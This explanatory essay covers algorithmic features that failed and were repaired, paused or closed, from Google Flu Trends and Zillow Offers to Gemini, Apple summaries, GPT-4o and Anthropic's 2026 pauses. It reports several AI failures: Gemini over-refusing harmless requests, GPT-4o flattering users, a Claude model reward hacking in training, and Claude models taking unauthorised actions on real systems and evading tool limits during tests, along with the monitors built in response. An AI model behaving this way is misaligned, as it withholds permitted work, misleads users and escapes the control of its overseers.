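Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)). β₀ and β₁ come from fitting the equation to past data, and ε is the remaining error. If β₁ were 1, doubling the odds of a flu search would double the estimated odds of a flu visit, raising an estimate of 2% to about 3.9%.

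This equation has two parameters, which any engineer could read, compared with millions in the photo app from the urn example. The system had mostly learned which queries to use. On 42 later weeks of data, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, out of a maximum of 1. Ginsberg and colleagues still warned that panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular cold remedy could inflate the estimates. They did not intend the system to replace official reporting.

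### The missed wave and the long overestimate

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. The following spring a new strain, H1N1 ("swine flu"), reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation fell to 0.29 during the first wave, from March to August. Almost half the search volume in the model was for complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. People made fewer of these searches during the pandemic than the number of cases would have suggested, so the estimates were too low.

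In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, most of them less common. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8%. The new model's correlation for the first wave was 0.945, but Google had fitted it to that wave. The second wave is a better test because most of it came after the training data ended. The new model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one.

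This repair worked for a while, but from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013 the estimates were higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that Google's estimates also peaked three weeks late that winter.

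Google could have seen the problem earlier, since the CDC published new figures every week. Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google would keep updating the model annually. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), the company's own account of the failure, explains that Google had not done so because the 2009 model had performed well in the following years.

### Why the estimates went wrong

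In a March 2014 report in *Science*, Lazer and his co-authors blamed Google Flu Trends' errors on two things. One was overfitting, which happens when a model learns coincidences in its training data that won't recur. Google had searched 50 million queries for a match to 1,152 data points from only four winters. Anything that people look up mainly in winter will seem to track flu. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best-matching topics, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply when the engineers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

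The cut-off at 45 kept out these obviously irrelevant queries, but it could not exclude queries about illness that followed the season more closely than the flu. If one query in 100,000 follows the winter for reasons unrelated to flu, there are 500 such candidates for 45 places. The resulting model partly detects winter, so it works well until flu arrives in spring, as it did in 2009.

Overfitting explains the missed wave better than it explains two years of estimates that were nearly always too high. To explain those estimates, the researchers pointed to changes in Google's own search service. Google reported in June 2011 that it was suggesting further searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. After these changes, someone who searched for the flu might also search for treatments, and Flu Trends could count both searches.

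Suppose such prompts lead each ill person to make 50% more flu searches. Q rises by half, the number of patients stays the same, and with β₁ at 1, an estimate that should be 2% becomes about 3%. Engineers call this drift. The relation between a model's inputs and the thing it estimates changes after training, while the model keeps its old parameters. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Google's search engineers could make the flu estimates worse by improving search for customers, without changing the Flu Trends code.

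The evidence for this cause is suggestive. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. Outsiders could not test the idea directly because Google kept the list of queries secret. Google had a reason to do so, because when *The New York Times* printed one of the queries at the launch in 2008, traffic on that query rose immediately, according to Copeland and colleagues.

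Google's explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu throughout the winter of 2012–13. Google had software to remove sudden spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but it did not catch a surge that lasted a whole season.

Lazer and colleagues doubted this, because the 2009 model had worked during media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. That objection is weaker than it seems, since Google had fitted the model to data from both periods, and Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks of spring 2009 from their comparison because of intense media attention. A stronger objection is that in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed, the estimate was already about 65% too high.

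Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) used Google's search data to rebuild the original model in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. Over 21 weeks from December 2011, the query "rsv", which refers to a different respiratory virus, supplied an average of 24.5% of the model's signal, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms". Because the equation used only the total of all the queries, refitting it could not reduce the weight of one misleading query. Drift, news coverage and a poor choice of queries could all have pushed the estimates in the same direction, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

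### Repairs by outsiders

The repair that Lazer and colleagues proposed did not depend on settling the cause. In simplified form, their equation was

cₜ = α + β₁gₜ + β₂cₜ₋₂ + β₃(gₜ₋₂ − cₜ₋₂)

where cₜ is the CDC's figure for week t, gₜ is Google's estimate, and α and the βs are numbers fitted to past data. The last term contains Google's error from two weeks earlier, the most recent one that anybody could know. If Google was 3 points too high then, it is probably still too high now, and a negative β₃ subtracts some of the excess. The full equation also includes the error from three weeks earlier and the time of year. The owner of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy can correct it in the same way, without opening it.

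In the researchers' first test, Flu Trends alone missed the CDC's figure by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A model using only older CDC figures and the season missed by 0.311, and one that also used Google's estimates missed by 0.232. Google's estimates were therefore less accurate than a forecast from older official data, but adding them improved that forecast. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, also found that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the error, by 16.0% to 52.7% on data not used for fitting.

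Other researchers built more elaborate repairs. The table compares the original estimates with repaired ones. Each row uses a different measure of error, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Repair | Period | Measure of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with CDC data and past errors (Lazer and colleagues) | 2013–14 | Average error, in percentage points | 0.211 | 0.085 |
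| ARGO (Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*) | 2009–15 | Typical error, where repeating last week's CDC figure scores 1 | 2.216 | 0.608 |
| Separate treatment of groups of queries (Lampos and colleagues) | 2008–13 | Average error as a share of the CDC figure | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Correction with three weeks of past data (Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*) | 2010–15, without 2012–13 | Average squared error | 0.382 | 0.215 |

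ARGO addresses drift most directly. It combines the CDC's figures for the past 52 weeks with 100 search queries, each with its own weight. Every week, the software refits the model to the latest two years of data, with a penalty that sets unhelpful weights to zero and leaves about 14 queries in use. If people start typing a query for a new reason, its weight can shrink within weeks.

Over the whole period, Flu Trends did more than twice as badly as the simple method of repeating last week's official figure, mostly because of 2012–13. ARGO did about 40% better than the simple method. A model that used only the last three CDC figures scored 0.957, against 1 for the simple method, so recent official data alone did not explain ARGO's advantage. ARGO still missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, and Yang and colleagues warned that an abrupt change to the search engine would affect its accuracy, though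 they expected it to recover quickly.

Kandula and Shaman's correction lowered the average squared error by 44%, so the typical error fell by about a quarter. In 2012–13, the year of the worst failure, the squared error fell by 89% according to their detailed results, although their summary gives 80%. They also made the comparison fairer to Google by including the CDC's first releases, the provisional figures that officials have to use during an outbreak. The CDC revises these figures as late reports come in. Outside 2012–13, the corrected search estimates were closer to the final figures than the first releases were.

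In most of these tests, the researchers designed their repairs already knowing where the original had failed. But Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based estimates made no large errors in the winters of 2017–18 and 2018–19, when the United States had unusually large and long outbreaks. Flu Trends could evidently have been repaired.

### Google's own repairs and the closure

Google knew this too. Copeland and colleagues tested several repairs on the week in January 2013 when the model had estimated 10.56% and the CDC had reported 4.52%. Retraining the old model on newer data lowered the estimate to 8.21%. Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and penalises large weights, lowered it to 5.82%.

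It is unclear which of these repairs Google used in the following season. Lazer and colleagues thought Google had adopted Elastic Net and a way of dampening surges caused by the news. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, describes a retrained model that still used the original method. Either way, the new estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above the CDC's.

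In October 2014 Google adopted the outsiders' main idea for its United States model and began feeding it CDC figures during the season. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement over earlier versions across the regions. In Yang and colleagues' national figures, however, the model's typical error was 30% smaller than that of repeating the previous week's number, which was the best result for Flu Trends in any regular season they studied. One winter of results is not enough to tell whether the repair had succeeded.

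Google's engineers had a better model by then. On 3 August 2015, members of the Flu Trends team and Lampos published the study that appears in the table. Adding two-week-old CDC figures reduced the average error further, to 7.3%, compared with 14.3% for a model that used only those figures.

Seventeen days later, Google closed Flu Trends. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the team would no longer maintain its own website, which ended new public estimates for flu and dengue, a tropical disease Google had tracked the same way. Google kept the historical estimates online and continued to supply search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and the CDC so that they could build their own models.

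The announcement gave no reason for the decision. Kandula and Shaman suspect that the service's reputation for overestimating flu contributed to it. Google told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the change did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data. Both could be true, since a company can trust its data and still grow tired of defending its estimates in public. Flu Trends was also free, and as with Trending, a feature that earns little may not be worth keeping even if engineers can repair it.

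The arrangement also had advantages for public health. The best repairs needed official figures and regular attention, which disease researchers were well placed to provide. The researchers could now choose their own models and publish how those models worked, although they still depended on Google for the search data.

Google also kept working on estimating flu rates from searches. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, uses a language model to turn large numbers of searches into a compact numerical summary. With search data alone, the method estimates US flu rates as well as or better than existing methods that combine several models. A Tom's Hardware article, *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*, raised the possibility that the public service might return, but the paper describes a method and did not restore the website.

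### Zillow Offers

Flu Trends was a side project for Google, but Zillow closed a business that brought in most of its revenue. Zillow runs websites where Americans look up homes, and in 2018 it began buying homes through Zillow Offers to renovate and resell at a profit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, Zillow Offers relied on the Zestimate, Zillow's software for estimating what a home should sell for. Zillow could now lose money on any house it bought if the estimate was too high.

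Valuation errors do not cancel out in such a business. Suppose two identical houses will each sell for $400,000, and the software values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The average error is zero, but if the company offers those prices, the owner of the first house will probably refuse and the owner of the second will accept, leaving the company with the house it overpaid for. No published figures show how much this effect contributed to Zillow's losses, but it means that a company buying houses needs better forecasts than a website that only displays estimates.

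In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get (Zillow, 2021). The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax, and the company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

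Zillow had already stopped signing new contracts in October, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it made the pause permanent and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, it still had about 7,000 homes to sell for $2.8 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review puts the average loss on homes sold in the fourth quarter at $25,000. It also calls $881 million a write-down, but the *Wall Street Journal* headline it cites gives that sum as the business's loss for all of 2021.

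Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, pointed out that Zillow Offers had served "only a small portion of our customers", but it had brought in $1.17 billion of the company's $1.74 billion revenue that quarter. Revenue is a poor guide to what the business was worth to Zillow, since selling a $400,000 house brings in $400,000 even at a loss. The part of the company that ran the websites and sold advertising to estate agents made a pre-tax profit of $130 million. Still, closing Zillow Offers meant giving up about two-thirds of the company's revenue and laying off a quarter of its staff, which is a much larger change than removing a sidebar.

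Barton said Zillow was closing the business because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He argued that expanding it would make the company's earnings and finances too volatile. RealTrends (2021) reports that he expected the return on each home to fall by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters, to a loss of 5% to 7%. By this account, the problem was the unpredictability of the market, and a better model would not have saved the business.

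An article in MIT Sloan Management Review instead uses Zillow as an opening example of "algorithmic inertia", in which an organisation relies on a model to follow changes in its surroundings but fails to keep pace with them. The idea comes from an in-depth study of the credit-rating agency Moody's in the period before the 2008 financial crisis, so the article is limited evidence about what happened inside Zillow.

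Zillow's own figures give their view some support. Flu Trends' estimates could be checked against CDC data within about two weeks. Zillow learned what a house was worth only after renovating and selling it, and it was buying three houses for every one it sold. Shortages of renovation and resale capacity delayed sales, and therefore the evidence that Zillow was paying too much. Even with the same model, Zillow would have limited its losses by buying fewer houses until the earlier ones had sold. Lower offers would have given it a margin for error, though more owners would have refused them.

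Barton ruled out continuing to expand, but Zillow's statement does not show whether a smaller, more cautious business could have made money. Unlike Flu Trends, Zillow Offers has no public record of a successful repair, so it is unclear whether it could have been fixed. Zillow kept the Zestimate on its websites, where the company does not have to buy homes at the prices it predicts.

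## Generative AI features that were paused, narrowed or restored, 2024–2026

Zillow closed Offers for good, but some companies switch off a feature and promise to bring it back. Google did this in 2024 with Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and Apple did in 2025 with its summaries of news alerts. Both features used generative AI, which produces new text or images, and both returned within nine months.

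### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation from text descriptions to its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard. Within three weeks the app was notorious for showing people of the wrong ethnicity in historical scenes and for underrepresenting or leaving out white people. Google paused all generation of images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

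Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), and named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly called for something specific. Google wanted its users around the world to see some variety when they asked for football players, for example, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies the person's ethnicity. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests.

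The first fault was a side effect of Google's attempt to avoid pictures in which everyone has the same ethnicity. The excess caution probably had a similar cause, since Google had also tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 requests for pictures of people leave ethnicity open and 100 specify a person or a period. A rule that always varies the people shown improves the 900 and spoils many of the 100. A team that tests the rule only on requests such as "a footballer" or "a dog walker" will see the improvement and miss this side effect. To apply the rule selectively, the app must distinguish the two kinds of request, and some, such as "a sea captain in 1750", are hard to classify. If the app classifies 95% of each kind correctly, 45 of the open requests lose their variety, and 5 of the specific ones can still produce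 the wrong people, where a single screenshot is enough to embarrass the company.

Raghavan described what the feature did wrong but not how it had been tuned. "Tuning" could mean training the model further on chosen examples, or adding instructions to each request before the model receives it. The difference matters for repair because an engineer can delete an instruction in minutes, but undoing training requires an earlier copy of the model or more training.

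Google switched off only part of the feature. Users could still request images of a dragon or a teapot, and Imagen 2, the model that generated the images, remained in service. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the app's responses "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch procedures and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

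On 28 August 2024, 188 days after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3, made unspecified technical improvements, run red-teaming exercises and improved the sets of requests it used for testing. Paying subscribers got the function first, starting in English, so any remaining errors would reach fewer people. The app still would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or any images of minors, and Google warned that not every picture would be perfect.

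Google published no error rates from before or after the pause. It changed the model and the testing together, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped, or whether Imagen 2 could have been repaired. The six-month pause is weak evidence that the repair was hard, since Google may have spent part of it waiting for Imagen 3. Still, the company knew the causes, at least in outline, a day after the pause began, and had no quick fix it was willing to release.

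### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple gave less explanation than Google. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, can combine several notifications from one app into one short summary. In December 2024, the week the features launched in the United Kingdom, some iPhones displayed a summary under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC reported that the rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

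The BBC complained to Apple and found that it was probably not the only publisher affected. In November, a summary of alerts from *The New York Times* had apparently included the words "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Later summaries under the BBC's logo included false claims that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet been played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

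The Netanyahu error shows why the task is hard. An alert is already a summary, so almost every word in it matters, and dropping the word "warrant" turns a report of an arrest warrant into a report of an arrest. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* argues that Apple could solve the problem only by letting the software read more, either inside the news app or through the links in the alerts. Apple had no plans to do this, and heise thought it would be hard to reconcile with the company's emphasis on privacy.

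Apple did not respond publicly at first. In early January 2025, a BBC spokesperson said it was essential that Apple fix the problem urgently because it had "happened multiple times", according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). Apple then told the BBC that a software update would make clear when AI had written a summary. Heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that Apple also said the summaries were optional and that it was improving them with users' feedback. Many critics thought this did not go far enough.

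After another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* alerts, Apple disabled the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the change came first in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system, and that Apple was working on improvements. The public release followed later that month. In its release notes, reproduced by MacTrast, Apple said that users who opt in will see the summaries again once they become available.

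Critics disagreed with Apple about when the feature should return. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that without human oversight, companies could not systematically guarantee that a model would never make things up. The press group's standard might therefore have kept the feature off permanently.

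Apple ended it after about eight months. The summaries returned to test versions of iOS 26 in July 2025 and to the public in September, with several visible changes:

- Users can turn summaries on or off for news and entertainment apps separately from other apps.
- Red text warns of possible errors when somebody first enables summaries for these apps.
- The summaries appear in italics, above a note that reads "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

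Reports differ on whether AI summaries of news notifications are on by default in iOS 26 beta 4. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a screen on which users opt in or out. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reports that the summaries turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence.

The new label repairs part of the harm even if the summaries are no more accurate. Much of the BBC's complaint was that false news appeared in its name. Readers can now see that Apple's software wrote the text, though they can still believe a false summary. According to heise, the BBC asked Apple not to bring the summaries back.

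Apple told users that it had improved the summaries, but it published no error rates and did not identify the cause of the old mistakes. Testers of the July version still found some odd results, including a summary of five news items that contained the phrase "smell and age intelligence". 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week in the old version, across all apps, but could not recall any since the feature returned.

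If errors had still occurred at random about once a week, the chance of even four weeks without one would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The summaries on the writer's phone had probably improved, unless the writer was reading them less closely. But a single user would easily miss one error a year, and across 100 million devices that rate would produce about 270,000 false summaries a day.

### One model behind many features

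Apple suspended notification summaries only for news and entertainment apps. The phones kept summarising notifications from other apps, with the summaries now in italics. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that an on-device model with about three billion parameters summarises notifications, text messages and emails. Outside developers can also use the model in their own apps.

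Twitter used its saliency model mainly to crop images, so removing automatic cropping everywhere would have left the model with little use. When a feature built on a general-purpose model is removed, the model can remain in use in many other features, with whatever weakness caused the problem. A model that drops the word "warrant" from a headline might also drop "if" from a message about meeting for dinner, where no broadcaster would have reason to complain.

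*On-Device Foundational Biases*, a report published by the non-profit AI Forensics in February 2026, tested Apple's on-device model. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model's summaries invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed stereotypes. A Google model about a third of the size invented associations in only 6% of cases, so the need to fit a small model on a phone cannot explain the whole problem. In another test, on 200 artificial news stories, summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was white, 64% if Black and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian.

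AI Forensics found that the model could still add details of its own a year after Apple had suspended the news summaries, and months after it had restored them. The percentages don't show how often ordinary notifications contain such errors, because AI Forensics reached the model through Apple's developer tools and chose ambiguous texts to expose its assumptions.

Companies also have more reason to repair a model that several features share. Fixing Facebook's Trending would have improved only Trending, which few people used. When Apple improves its summarising model, messages and emails may benefit as well as news, and Google was going to develop Imagen 3 anyway. This may explain why both companies restored features that had embarrassed them. But a promise to restore a feature does not guarantee that it will return. Google also meant its block on the label "gorilla" to be temporary, and it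 was still in place eight years later.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI avoided a gap in service by rolling back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April, so some users had the faulty version for four or five days. The rollback also delayed planned improvements, such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data.

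OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). On 2 May it explained in more detail that training combines several reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights can reverse the model's preference. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT whether to quit a steady job and sell candles. The scores below are invented.

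| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Combined, thumbs at 20% | Combined, thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the user's courage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With a weight of w on the thumbs signal, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The two scores are equal when w is one third. Training favours the frank answer below that weight and the flattering one above it, although neither signal has changed. In practice there are many signals and many kinds of question, so engineers can't calculate this threshold the same way and have to find it by testing.

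OpenAI did not catch the update's sycophancy in testing, and had no test specifically for it. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the fault, so a flattering model could be expected to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

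OpenAI had identified a plausible cause within a week, though it described its assessment as early and had not isolated the effect of each change. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The rollback removed the added flattery but not the underlying tendency, and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that experts saw no easy fix for it. OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several personalities. One such personality, Nerdy, later caused references to goblins to spread through the company's models.

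### Blocked health summaries

Rolling back Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, would have been a poor remedy because the known faults concerned particular questions. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported on misleading health summaries. According to TechBriefly (2026), searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned figures that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

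A summary like this can be accurate for some readers but dangerous for others. Suppose the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 50 units in men and 35 in women. If the summary gives only the limit of 50, a woman with a result of 42 might think it is normal and skip her next appointment.

Google stopped showing summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". Android Authority notes that Google removed them only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. *The Guardian* then used the abbreviation for liver function test, searching for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", and both still produced summaries. Several hours after *The Guardian*'s article appeared, the news site TechCrunch found that none of the reworded searches produced a summary. Google may have widened the block in response, but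 it did not confirm this.

Google still invited people to ask the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Storyboard18. TechSpot reports that several other incorrect or misleading summaries from the original investigation also remained online.

Google Photos chooses its labels from a limited list, so blocking "gorilla" stops every use of that label. Blocking questions is harder because people can word them in any number of ways. If a test has four names, and there are five ways of saying "normal range" and six ways of phrasing the question, that makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 versions, and a block on two exact phrases covers two of them. Google could block the whole topic instead, but it would need software to recognise the topic and would lose good summaries along with bad ones.

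Google never publicly identified what had caused the omissions. A spokesperson said the company does not comment on individual removals and makes "broad improvements" when summaries miss context. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* reports that the company also defended the summaries' general reliability and said its own clinicians assess disputed cases. Because of the no-comment policy, the blocked summaries could return unannounced, and outsiders would have to repeat the searches to find out.

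### Anthropic's pauses of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documented its 2026 pauses in more detail than Google or Apple had. These pauses affected model training and testing, not a customer feature. The first was a rollback during training. In February, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

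Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, from before the habits appeared. It changed the training tasks that had encouraged them and resumed training. The company lost three days of training, but no customer had used the faulty version. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated those only after repairing them.

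These repairs did not prevent more serious incidents in the summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The company had removed the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and an outside tester had left the internet accessible by mistake. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident. The institute had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

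Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped some of the riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which had taken similar measures, was stopping development altogether.

During the pause, Anthropic built software that watches for a model probing its test environment too aggressively, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved the riskiest tests to better-isolated machines. By 31 August the cybersecurity tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks remained paused.

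Anthropic used this pause mainly to fix the models' environment. Its preliminary view was that the models had explained away signs that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. It suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed. Blocking an escape prevents the damage but leaves those tendencies in place, as the company acknowledged.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, some on US government agency websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic considered these actions much less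 severe than the summer's incidents and their effects minimal.

In August, Anthropic made internet isolation the default only for cybersecurity tests. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The UK institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its own cybersecurity tests.

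Suspending access to the live web prevents a model under test from submitting a form to a real agency, but it doesn't change the model, and Anthropic had seen unintended actions in its internal use of Claude as well as in evaluations. The suspension also prevents staff from observing how a model treats real websites before customers use it on them. Copies of websites are safer, but a model may behave differently if it suspects they are fake. In the July incidents, Anthropic thought that telling Claude it had no internet access, when it did, may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

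Anthropic has not reported restoring the access, but its August guidance for outside testers suggests a condition under which it might. Anthropic acknowledges in the guidance that some evaluations need the internet. Before allowing it for unreleased models, the company would work with the testers to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run in which a model went beyond its task.

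## Facebook's feed ranking, which was adjusted and kept

Few people used Facebook's Trending module, but nearly everyone who opens the site sees the main feed, and the company earns its money from the ads between posts. Facebook has never removed the software that ranks the feed, but it has changed it many times, often to deal with the effects of an earlier change.

Facebook originally listed the newest posts first. By 2010 it was using a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster with the post's type and age. Engineers wrote the rules for closeness and decided how much more a photo should count than text. Machine learning later took over most of that work, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

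### How predicted engagement orders the feed

The order of posts in a feed matters because people rarely reach the end. In 2016 Instagram, which Facebook owns, reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A company would like to rank posts in a way that keeps people satisfied for years, but it can't measure how much one post contributes to that. It can, however, see immediately whether someone likes, comments on or shares the post. These actions are called engagement, and most social networks rank posts mainly by how much engagement they expect each one to get.

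For each user, Facebook's software gathers the available posts from friends, groups and followed pages. A learned model then predicts how likely the user is to respond in each possible way, using what Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes as thousands of signals. Ordinary code turns the predictions into a score:

score = a × Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted chance of one kind of response, such as a comment, and wₖ is the number of points Facebook gives that kind of response. The code multiplies each pₖ by its wₖ, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by a, which depends on how close the user is to the poster. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top, apart from some adjustments for variety.

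The chances come from a model whose parameters nobody chose, but people at Facebook set the weights and can change one in minutes. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on internal documents, gives the values for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. A comment of about five words could qualify as significant. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

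Suppose one of a user's friends posts a photo of her garden and another posts a story about higher parking charges. The chances of engagement below are invented and unrealistically high, since Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that people engage with at under 1% on most platforms.

| Response | Weight | Garden photo | Parking story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| "Love" | 5 | 2% | 0% |
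| "Angry" | 5 | 0% | 8% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **0.75** |

The parking story ranks first. If Facebook cuts the weight of "angry" to 1.5, the parking story's score falls to 0.47 and the garden story moves to the top. The order changes when the weight drops below 3.125, although the model's predictions stay the same.

But removing all the points for anger can still leave an infuriating post at the top, because people who are angry about parking also tend to write comments about it. If the chance of a significant comment on the parking story were 2% instead of 1%, the story would score 0.65 even with "angry" worth zero points, and would still rank above the garden post.

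### The change of January 2018

In late 2017 people were liking, commenting and resharing less. Facebook responded with a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", which used the weights above. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a way to show people more from friends and family and less from businesses and the media. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one of his reasons was research suggesting that material from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being.

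Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company tried three strengths of the new measure on some users before launch. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that the surveys, as the internal note described them, did not ask about the content of posts or comments. A 20-word comment earned 30 points regardless of what it said.

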